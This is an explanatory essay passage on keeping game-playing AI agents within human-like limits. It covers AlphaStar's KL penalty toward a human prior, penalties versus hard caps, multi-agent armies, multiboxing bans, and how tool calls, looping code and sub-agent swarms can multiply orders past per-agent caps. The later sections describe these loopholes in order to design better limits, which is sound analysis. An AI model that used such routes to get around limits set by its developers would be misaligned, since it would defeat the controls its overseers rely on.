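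The highlight would also alert the person to events they had missed. To separate this effect from that of better allocation, another group could see an unranked mark on every area where something important had changed. If these marks helped as much as the agent's choice, people's main problem would be failing to notice things, whereas if the agent's choice helped much more, it would be deciding what to do first.

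Researchers could also give the agent a human disadvantage by making it wait two ticks whenever it switches to a different part of the map. They would have to train a new agent under this rule, because one trained without the delay would switch too often. The fall in win rate would measure how much the agent gains from switching without delay. Straka and colleagues released their training code and a simulator that runs over 40 million ticks a second on one graphics processor, so this test would be practical. Their experiments varied the training method but not where the agent was allowed to act.

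## Keeping control human-like through training

DeepMind let the October 2019 version of AlphaStar select any scattered set of soldiers without using selection boxes, and attributed the agent's rare use of this ability to its training. This approach saves developers from writing a rule for every way a program might outdo a human hand. But the agent can still do whatever the interface allows, so the approach works only if the agent keeps its human-like habits through a long period of training that rewards winning.

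### How AlphaStar learned from people

Vinyals and colleagues began by training a network on 971,000 recorded games by players rated above 3,500, the top 22%. At each moment of a game, the network assigned a probability to every possible action, and training raised the probability of the action the person had taken. The result is a *policy*, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in every situation. When developers use such a policy to keep a later agent close to human play, it serves as a *human prior*.

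The agent started its reinforcement learning as a copy of this policy. From then on it played for wins, but it also received a penalty whenever its probabilities differed from those of the human prior. The penalty used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all actions of P(action) × ln(P(action) / Q(action))

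P and Q are the probabilities that two policies give to the same actions in the same situation, and ln is the natural logarithm. The result is zero if the policies agree completely.

Suppose banelings are approaching a crowd of soldiers. The human prior assigns 99.9% probability to sending away half the crowd as a block and 0.1% to sending away every other soldier in a chessboard pattern. After further training, the agent does each half the time. KL(agent ‖ prior) is then 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.001) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.999) = 2.76, while KL(prior ‖ agent) is only 0.69. The first version mainly penalises an agent for doing things people hardly ever do, whereas the second mainly penalises it for no longer doing what people usually do. The first is therefore the better choice for developers who want to discourage superhuman control.

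AlphaStar's developers mainly wanted the human prior to help the agent discover strategies. An agent that has learned to fight with ground soldiers will do worse at first if it tries aircraft, because it can't use them well yet. Random experiments would almost never produce the thousands of orders needed to build aircraft and fight with them effectively. The penalty kept the agent trying things that people do. In some games, the agent also earned extra rewards for following the build order or unit mix of a randomly chosen human game.

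### How much the human data helped

Vinyals and colleagues measured how each use of human data affected the agent's strength. They used the same Elo scale as in their test of action caps, on which the easiest built-in opponent has a rating of 418.

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
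| The same, with the penalty and rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Reinforcement learning without the penalty improved on imitation by only 84 points. Adding the penalty gained another 380 points, a gap at which the stronger agent wins at least seven games in ten. The agent without human data was weaker than the easiest built-in opponent. The training runs were as short as those in the test of action caps, so an agent trained for much longer might need the penalty less.

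In this test, staying close to human play made the agent stronger, which gave DeepMind a good reason to keep the penalty. But the ratings don't show whether the agent still selected units as people do. The final agents were far stronger on the public ladder than the agent that had only learned to imitate, so the penalty clearly allowed large changes in play, and the way the agents selected units could have changed too.

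### Did AlphaStar leave free selection unused?

Vinyals and colleagues write that the agent "does not seem to exploit" its free selection of units or its extra accuracy outside the camera view, and they attribute this to the human prior. The only evidence they cite is the statement by co-author TLO, which doesn't mention how the agent selected units or how accurately it aimed outside the view.

Opponents would also find it hard to notice free selection, because they see soldiers moving but not how the other player selected them. To show that the human prior was the cause, researchers would have to compare the selections of agents trained with and without the penalty. DeepMind trained both kinds for the test above but published only their ratings.

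DeepMind released the replays of AlphaStar's online games, so researchers could measure what share of its orders went to a set of units that no single selection box could have captured. They could then compare that share with those of human players and of an agent trained only to imitate them. If the final agent gave many more such orders than the imitation agent, further training had weakened the human habit of selecting units that fit in one box. The count would need to allow for control groups, which also let people command scattered units.

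In ladder replays from the summer of 2019, opponents believed to be AlphaStar differed clearly from human players in using no control groups. Korzekwa, who had never heard of high-level play without them, recounts that Lowko, a Dutch player who broadcasts his games, became suspicious of an opponent who dropped workers into his base to attack his soldiers. The replay showed that the opponent had used no control groups. Other players shared replays of suspected AlphaStar opponents that showed the same thing. Some players may have identified the program by its lack of control groups, so the agreement between the replays is weaker evidence than it seems.

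A human prior can preserve only the habits that the agent's action format records. Strong players use control groups all the time, but AlphaStar had no action for saving or recalling a group. DeepMind read the human games through the raw interface, which lists the units that received each order but not the keys or boxes the player used to select them. Clicking on eight soldiers one at a time and recalling the same eight with one key therefore look the same in this format. The extra effort appears, at most, as a longer wait before the order, and reinforcement learning can teach the agent to shorten that wait.

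In the replays Korzekwa looked at, the suspected AlphaStar accounts also reached at most 380 APM, and not during combat. That is well below the combat peaks against MaNa, but DeepMind had since tightened the caps, so the lower speed can't be attributed to the human prior.

### A penalty for splitting the army

Developers can also penalise a particular superhuman habit directly. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) describes this approach and an alternative, both meant to make agents act like people. Some researchers penalise behaviour that people don't show, such as spinning or shaking, but the penalties take considerable effort to design. Others train agents on recordings of people, but the quality of the recordings often limits how well the agents perform.

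A direct penalty on splitting an army could be

reward = result of the game − λ × (separately ordered groups − allowance)

The result is 1 or −1, as in AlphaStar's training. The software counts the groups in each five-second period and adds up any excess above the agent's allowance across the whole game. Periods within the allowance add nothing. The number λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty.

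Suppose the allowance is four groups, and the agent could split its army into twelve during a ten-second battle. That is eight groups too many in each of two periods, so the penalty is 16 × λ. If the split raises the chance of winning by five percentage points, it adds 0.10 to the expected reward. With λ = 0.002 the penalty is 0.032, so the agent does better by splitting. The table shows what it would do at other values of λ.

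| Increase in the chance of winning | Gain in reward | λ = 0.002, penalty 0.032 | λ = 0.01, penalty 0.16 | λ = 0.05, penalty 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.02 | Keeps to four groups | Keeps to four groups | Keeps to four groups |
| 5 points | 0.10 | Splits | Keeps to four groups | Keeps to four groups |
| 20 points | 0.40 | Splits | Splits | Keeps to four groups |
| 50 points | 1.00 | Splits | Splits | Splits |

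The penalty works in minor fights, where superhuman control matters little, but fails in the battles that decide games. λ would have to exceed 0.125 to prevent this split even when it would turn a certain loss into a certain win. The agent would then create a fifth group for five seconds only if doing so raised its chance of winning by more than six percentage points, whereas a professional would often do it for a much smaller gain.

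Under a hard limit, the software refuses any order that would create a fifth group, so the agent can't create one however much it would gain. The limit also applies in every match, against any opponent, whereas a penalty works only through the habits the agent formed in training.

Under both approaches, the software also has to count groups that are still carrying out old orders. Otherwise, an agent could send out four groups every five seconds and have twelve moving after fifteen seconds without exceeding the allowance.

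### The price of departing from human play

The KL penalty has a price too. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy for an agent that maximises its reward minus β times its KL divergence from a prior:

new probability ∝ prior probability × e^(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means the agent calculates the right-hand side for every action and then scales the results so they add up to 1. A larger β keeps the agent closer to the prior.

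In the baneling example, the chessboard pattern had a prior probability of 0.1%. Suppose it raises the expected reward by 0.10 over sending away a block. With β = 0.1, its probability rises by a factor of about e, to 0.27%, so the agent still almost always behaves like a person. With β = 0.01, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the agent chooses the chessboard 96% of the time.

Even a very rare action needs only a modest gain in reward to overcome the penalty. With β = 0.01, an action that people take once in a thousand times has to add 0.069 to the reward before the agent chooses it half the time. An action that people take once in a million times has to add 0.138, only twice as much. The penalty rules out an action completely only if the prior gives it a probability of exactly zero, and a neural network normally gives every permitted action at least a tiny probability.

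The formula describes a single decision and assumes that training finds the best policy. In StarCraft, an agent makes thousands of decisions and may never discover that an unusual selection would help. It may therefore continue to play like a person partly because its training was incomplete, in which case more training would make its play less reliably human-like.

### Clicks copied from people

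Imitation also copies human habits that are useless to a program. In a January 2019 online essay, Aleksi Pietikäinen argued that this had led DeepMind to set its action caps too high. According to the website Boing Boing, he suspected that AlphaStar had learned needless clicking from people and could not unlearn it. If so, DeepMind would have had to loosen the caps, and the agent would have used the extra actions for superhuman bursts in combat.

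Suppose an agent is capped at 50 actions in five seconds and wastes half of them on repeated clicks. That leaves 25 useful actions, perhaps about as many as a person takes. If further training replaces the wasted clicks with useful orders, the agent can take 50 useful actions under the same cap.

In *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, a commenter objected that AlphaStar's clicks were either needless, in which case its high APM made it look faster than it was, or effective, in which case it had evidently unlearned the habit of needless clicking. The commenter granted that the criticism would hold if the agent had turned its needless clicks into effective ones after DeepMind raised the cap, but thought the essay argued the opposite.

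The evidence supports this modified version better than the original. Korzekwa found no needless clicking in AlphaStar's bursts of activity in combat against MaNa, and the final 2019 agents wasted a smaller share of their actions than human players did. AlphaStar could therefore unlearn much of the habit of needless clicking. Neither finding shows why DeepMind chose its caps.

Another, simpler explanation for the generous caps is that DeepMind based the 2018 values on human statistics, which include needless clicks whether or not AlphaStar copied any.

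In a Boing Boing forum thread about the essay, *Looks like the Deepmind Starcraft AI relied on superhuman speed after all* (2019), one commenter suggested that players click needlessly while they wait to control their soldiers in a fight, a habit that would be useless to a program without hands. Another pointed out that Pietikäinen called his argument "pure speculation" and hadn't tested it on the published replays. This commenter also saw a contradiction between Pietikäinen's claims that needless clicking was deeply ingrained and that the agent did no micro under a tight cap. The claims are compatible, because an agent that uses all its allowed actions on needless clicks has none left for micro.

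Developers can reduce the useless clicks an agent copies from human recordings without loosening its action cap. They can remove orders that change nothing from the recordings before training, or give the agent a small penalty for each action. The October 2019 cap also exempted duplicate actions, so repeated clicks did not count toward the agent's limit.

### Human-like driving after billions of steps

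Two recent studies of simulated driving measured how closely agents resemble people after long reinforcement learning. In both, the agents trained in *self-play*, where copies of the same agent drove the other cars. The researchers compared the agents' speed, distance from other road users and position on the road with recordings of real traffic, and combined the results into a realism score.

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) trained agents for one billion steps on 10,000 short traffic scenes. The human prior was a larger model that had learned from recorded driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) trained agents for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. For the result below, the prior had learned from only 30 minutes of human driving.

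| Agent | Realism, Chang and colleagues | Realism, Cornelisse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play without a human prior | 0.710 | 0.680 |
| Self-play with a human prior | 0.741 | 0.725 |
| Best imitation model | 0.766 | 0.755 |

In each study, the human prior closed a little over half of the gap between plain self-play and the best imitation model. Cornelisse and colleagues also tracked the KL divergence from the prior during training. It rose throughout without the penalty, which kept the agent close to the prior when applied. Both kinds of agent learned to reach their destinations about equally well, so task success alone would not have revealed the difference.

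The clearest difference was speed. Agents without the prior finished a trip in 3.8 seconds on average, and agents with it in 6.4 seconds, because training gave more credit for early arrival. Measured along the road, agents without the prior were on average 13.3 metres from where the human driver had been at the same moment, and the prior reduced this to 5.6 metres. When the other road users followed recorded human paths, the prior also reduced the share of trips in which the agent was at fault in a collision from 2.1% to 0.7%. Priors trained on more than 30 minutes of driving did not improve the realism score further.

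The form of the penalty also mattered. In one comparison, Chang and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a reward for actions that were likely under the prior. These agents scored 0.69 for realism, compared with 0.70 for agents trained only on the driving task and 0.73 for agents trained with the KL penalty. The reward also made the agents' behaviour less varied, while the KL penalty preserved the variety of human driving. For pedestrians and cyclists, removing the KL penalty from the full method lowered realism from 0.729 to 0.607.

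A human prior would probably constrain an agent less in StarCraft than in driving. An agent departs further from the prior when it gains more by doing so, and while a driving agent loses a few seconds by behaving like a person, a StarCraft agent may lose a battle. The driving agents also began with self-play, whereas AlphaStar began by imitating people. The driving studies therefore show how strongly a penalty pulls an agent towards human behaviour, but not how quickly an agent trained by imitation loses that behaviour.

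In addition to the penalty, Cornelisse and colleagues used a simulator that capped acceleration and prevented cars from sliding sideways. The human prior influenced how the agents drove within those limits. Developers of a StarCraft agent could similarly block selections that no human hand could make in the time available, and use a human prior to guide the agent's choice among the rest.

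## Limits when several agents or programs share an army

The rules so far restrict a single agent that commands a whole army. When developers divide the army among several agents, a rule has to specify whether its limit applies to each agent, each player or the whole army. This matters because a per-agent limit restricts the army less with every agent the developers add.

### Ten agents, each at a human rate

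AlphaStar's cap allowed 22 actions in five seconds. If ten agents share an army and each has the same cap, the army can receive 220 orders in five seconds even though no agent exceeds its cap. The table compares this with a single cap of 22 for the whole army.

| Agents sharing the army | Orders in 5 seconds, 22 per agent | Orders in 5 seconds, 22 per army | Average per agent under the army cap |
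|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 2 | 44 | 22 | 11 |
| 10 | 220 | 22 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 660 | 22 | 0.7 |

Other limits also multiply with the number of agents. If each agent may give only one order with one target at a time, ten agents can give ten different orders in the same game step. On a map where one camera like AlphaStar's covers about 3% of the area, ten can cover up to 28%.

In the opening scene, a single agent under the prototype's camera rule needs 17 actions, two of them camera moves. With a minimum gap of 0.23 seconds between actions, the 17 actions take 3.9 seconds. Two agents with their own cameras don't need the camera moves. One gives its two orders at the base in half a second, while the other gives its 13 orders in the main fight in three seconds.

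Even when the army's orders are capped, having several cameras is an advantage. A single agent that visits three fronts in five seconds has 19 of its 22 actions left for orders, while three agents watching one front each can use all 22 for orders between them.

Developers also have to decide whether to divide the army's budget of orders into fixed shares or let the agents draw on a common pool. In the earlier model of allocation, if two fronts offer 50 possible orders each and the army can give 20, the best 20 overall are worth 51.8, and the best ten on each front are worth 51.4, so fixed shares lose almost no value while both fronts are busy. But if one front needs no orders, the agent on the other can still give only ten, worth 25.7, while a common pool would let it give 20, worth 38.0. A common pool can run out just when one of the agents needs it most, however, so the agents have to coordinate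 their use of it.

### An agent for every unit

Some researchers give each unit its own agent. *QMIX* (2018) tests a learning method this way in StarCraft II fights with three to nine units on each side. The researchers switched off the units' automatic responses, such as shooting back when idle, so the agents had to order every attack. All agents on a team received the same reward, based on the total damage they dealt, with bonuses for each kill and for destroying the whole enemy group.

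*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) presents a benchmark that also gives each unit its own agent, which observes only a limited area around that unit. The paper contrasts this with the usual approach, in which one "puppeteer" agent controls the whole army.

Limiting each agent to one order at a time would have no effect here, because each agent commands only one unit. Nine agents can give nine different orders in every step, which would look to an opponent just like parallel control by a single program. The limited view does restrict the agents, since none sees the whole fight. That suits a benchmark meant to test cooperation, but it wouldn't make a match against a single human player fair.

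### Five copies of one network

In *Dota 2*, each of a team's five players controls one main character, called a hero. OpenAI Five played all five heroes on its team and beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019.

In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), a separate copy of the same neural network controlled each hero. The copies had identical parameters, the numbers a network learns in training, but each kept its own memory of the game. Teammates in Dota 2 share everything their side can see, so the copies received nearly identical observations. Each copy also received a few values specific to its hero, such as the distance to other units, and a signal identifying that hero.

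The game runs at 30 frames per second, and each copy chose an action every fourth frame. That allowed 450 actions a minute for each hero and 2,250 for the team. The actual rates were lower because a copy could choose to do nothing. Each action had a type, such as moving, attacking or casting a spell, and a target if it needed one.

A limit for each copy makes sense in Dota 2 because the opposing team also has five people. If the five copies had shared a StarCraft army against one person, the same limit would have given them five times as much control as their opponent. Berner and colleagues consider reaction time the most important measure of dexterity in Dota 2, but for StarCraft they name actions per minute, because a player has so many units to command.

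Five copies still have an advantage over five people. Each copy received all the information available to the team at every step, while a person has to click on different parts of the map and may need to tell teammates what is there. Berner and colleagues acknowledge this difference but don't believe it significantly biases the comparison.

Identical parameters probably also helped the copies coordinate, since the copies would tend to judge the same situation alike. In the first game against OG, the researchers used each copy's internal state to predict which enemy buildings its hero would help destroy. For several buildings, they correctly predicted that all five heroes would attack together. The copies could have coordinated by watching each other's heroes move, though, so the result doesn't show how much their shared parameters contributed. OpenAI found that the network could also play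 alongside human teammates without training for it, so a copy could be useful without four others like it.

The developers removed four items that let a player temporarily control several units: Illusion Rune, Helm of the Dominator, Manta Style and Necronomicon. They said they did this to avoid the technical complexity of letting an agent control multiple units, not to make the match fairer. The removal still limited each copy to one hero. A hand-written script controlled the courier, which carries purchases from the shop to the team's heroes, so no copy had to command it either.

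### Two people with one army

In 2015, Blizzard released the StarCraft II expansion *Legacy of the Void*, which added *Archon mode*. Two players control the same base and units in this mode, and either can give any order. Blizzard wrote in its announcement of the expansion that with twice as many commanders, things that were previously impossible "suddenly become expected", such as spreading out a group of marines in one fight while landing troops in two other places.

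Blizzard's *Teaming Up*, a guide to the mode, suggests that one player manage the base while the other commands the army, or that each lead half of an attack from two directions. A player can press Alt with a number to put selected units into their own control group and remove them from their partner's. This makes it clear who is responsible for which units, but the pair still has to agree on a plan. One player can place "attack", "defend" and "retreat" markers on the map for the other.

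When two players share an army, each has a pointer and a view. The limit on each player is the same as in an ordinary game, but the army can receive up to twice as many orders. Blizzard kept matches comparable by putting two commanders on each team and giving every pair a rating separate from the players' individual ones.

Two agents could share an army under the same conditions, and a match against a human Archon pair would be a natural comparison. But agents that exchange their full observations and plans within a game step would still avoid much of the work the humans have to do to coordinate. Developers who wanted to test decisions rather than communication could let the humans confer before each game, but they couldn't give them a shared memory.

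### One key press for many characters

Publishers of online role-playing games have had to decide how many characters one person may command. Some people use several accounts to play several characters at once, which is called *multiboxing*. With *input broadcasting*, software copies each key press to every open copy of the game, so a player can make ten characters cast a spell with one key press.

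The space game *EVE Online* restricted broadcasting from 1 January 2015. *Update regarding Multiboxing and input automation*, by CCP Falcon (2014), community manager for the game's developer, CCP, defined broadcasting and a related practice, multiplexing, as copying inputs, actions or events to several instances of the game. The restriction applied only to actions "with consequences in the EVE universe", such as controlling a ship, moving goods or interacting with another character. Players could still use broadcasting to log in or arrange their windows, and could still play several characters by hand.

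CCP applied the rule to modified hardware as well as software. A first breach led to a 30-day ban and a second to a permanent one. CCP Falcon presented the policy as a clarification after discussion among players and did not name a specific harm it was meant to prevent.

Blizzard gave a clearer reason when it restricted broadcasting in *World of Warcraft*. In a statement of 3 November 2020, reprinted in full in Blizzard Watch's *Blizzard is changing their policies* (2020), it prohibited software that mirrors keystrokes to several copies of the game. Blizzard said the use of such software to support "botting and automated gameplay" was having a growing negative effect. It planned to warn players first, then suspend or permanently close their accounts. Blizzard still allowed people to play several accounts at once, according to its support page, quoted in Rock Paper Shotgun's *World Of Warcraft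 is cracking down on multiboxing abuse*.

The 2020 wording covered only software. Blizzard's *Policy Update for Input Broadcasting* (2021) extended the ban to hardware and to any method that would "automate or streamline multi-boxing in any way". Blizzard added that mirroring disturbed the game for the vast majority of players, who control one account at a time. According to Blizzard Watch's *Blizzard is making multiboxing harder (again)* (2021), a player could still enter three sets of commands by hand on three keyboards.

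These rules limit how many characters can receive a command from one key press, but not the total number of characters. The speed of human hands then limits how many commands the group receives. If a person with ten characters presses 300 keys a minute, broadcasting each key press to all ten gives the group 3,000 commands a minute. Without broadcasting, the group receives 300, an average of 30 for each character.

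A ban on broadcasting alone would barely limit a program, because it can send a separate key press to each character within a fraction of a second. The publishers therefore also need their bans on automation.

Commands that continue without further input create another difficulty. After the 2020 statement, PC Gamer's *Blizzard is going to warn World of Warcraft multi-boxers* described a grey area for players who set five characters to follow a leader. Once each character has been told to follow, steering the leader moves the whole group without any copied key presses.

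In a reply to CCP Falcon, a player who used broadcasting to drop bombs in EVE objected that thirty people could organise the same attack, so the real problem was the bombs. This is a fair point about game balance. But thirty people have to gather and coordinate, and restricting broadcasting keeps that requirement in place even if the largest possible attack stays the same.

### One tool call at a time

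Developers of language-model agents can choose a setting similar to the one-order-at-a-time rule. These agents act through *tool calls*, which are structured requests for software to do something, such as look up the weather or send an email. One response can contain several tool calls.

OpenAI's *Function calling* says that setting `parallel_tool_calls` to false limits the model to zero or one call in a turn. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* describes a similar setting for Claude, which by default can make several calls in a turn. The developer's software may run those calls at the same time or in any order. In an example from LangChain, which makes a library for building agents, a user tells the model to call a tool twice, but it makes only one call because the developer has disabled parallel calls.

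Settings that disable parallel tool calls are mainly useful for reliability. OpenAI recommends disabling parallel calls for one small model from 2025 because it sometimes calls the same tool more than once. These settings don't impose a minimum time between calls, and a later version of Anthropic's guide specifies that the limit applies to each response. An agent can therefore make another call as soon as it receives the result of the last one.

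A single call can also contain many orders. OpenAI's guide includes an example of a tool that runs any Python code the model writes. If the code could reach StarCraft's raw interface, a model could pull back the twelve hurt soldiers in one call:

```
for soldier in hurt_soldiers:
    move(soldier, safe_point(soldier))
```

The software would record one tool call, but the game would receive twelve orders with twelve targets. The code could also loop for the next minute, checking every soldier's health in each game step, so one call could produce hundreds of orders without another response from the model. A script that turns a single "retreat" into thirty separate movements uses the same loophole, except that here the model writes the script itself.

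Some tools start other agents. In an example from *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegating work, a main agent has to check five web pages. It makes one call with one set of instructions and the five addresses, and each address becomes a task for a sub-agent.

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes a similar tool for the agent Pi. One call can specify up to eight tasks. A pool of four workers carries them out, so at most four run at once, whether or not the developer has limited the main agent to one call at a time. The tool doesn't count levels of delegation. If a developer also gave it to the sub-agents, each of the eight could start eight more tasks, for 64 in total.

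### Agents trained to run a swarm

Recent systems go further and train a model to divide work among sub-agents. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an *agent swarm* as a system in which one agent, the orchestrator, plans a task, creates sub-agents while it works, and combines their results. The sub-agents can have different roles and tools, and several can run at once.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* announcement, from January 2026, describes a model that can direct up to 100 sub-agents making up to 1,500 tool calls. The developer doesn't have to define the sub-agents or their tasks in advance. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) explains that the orchestrator can create a sub-agent as one of its actions and learns when to do so through reinforcement learning. For the later Kimi K2.6, the survey gives a maximum of 300 sub-agents and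 4,000 coordinated steps.

At these maximums, K2.5 would average 15 calls per sub-agent and K2.6 about 13 steps. The swarm would therefore grow by adding sub-agents without giving each one more work, so a limit on each sub-agent's calls would hardly affect this growth.

Adding agents doesn't speed up work proportionally. In the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a swarm of sub-agents finished broad searches up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. The F1 score, which combines the share of reported items that are correct with the share of correct items found, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. One likely reason for the modest speed-up is that some steps, such as planning the search and combining the results, have to happen in order. If such steps make up a fifth of a job, even 100 sub-agents can make it only 1 / (0.2 + 0.8 / 100) = 4.8 times as fast.

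A StarCraft battle might be easier to divide among sub-agents, because one can pull back a soldier on the left while another pulls one back on the right. But these numbers come from searches, where no opponent acts while the orchestrator plans, so they don't show how well a swarm would fight.

Some swarms have a group-wide limit. A prompt in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) tells the main agent that it can run up to 15 active agents on its computer. This limits how many agents work at once, but not how many actions they take.

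### Where to count the orders

Suppose an orchestrator makes one call that starts ten sub-agents. Each sub-agent then makes one call, whose code sends a separate order to each of thirty soldiers. Developers would count one action if they measure at the orchestrator, ten at the sub-agents, and 300 at the game.

| What the software counts | Result |
|---|---|
| The orchestrator's calls | 1 |
| Active sub-agents | 10 |
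| The sub-agents' calls | 10 |
| Orders that reach the game | 300 |

The limit has to cover the orders that reach the game, just as it must when a script works for a single agent. A monitoring layer like AlphaStar's can keep one list of orders for the whole army, whether they came from a network, a script or a sub-agent. It must not let each program open its own connection with a separate limit. It can also require all the programs to share one camera.

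If AlphaStar's cap applied to the whole army, the first 22 of the 300 orders could go through immediately. The last few would wait 65 seconds, by which time the soldiers they were meant to save would probably be dead. The swarm would therefore need a way to choose its most valuable orders before sending them. Adding sub-agents would help it find those orders but wouldn't let it send more orders.
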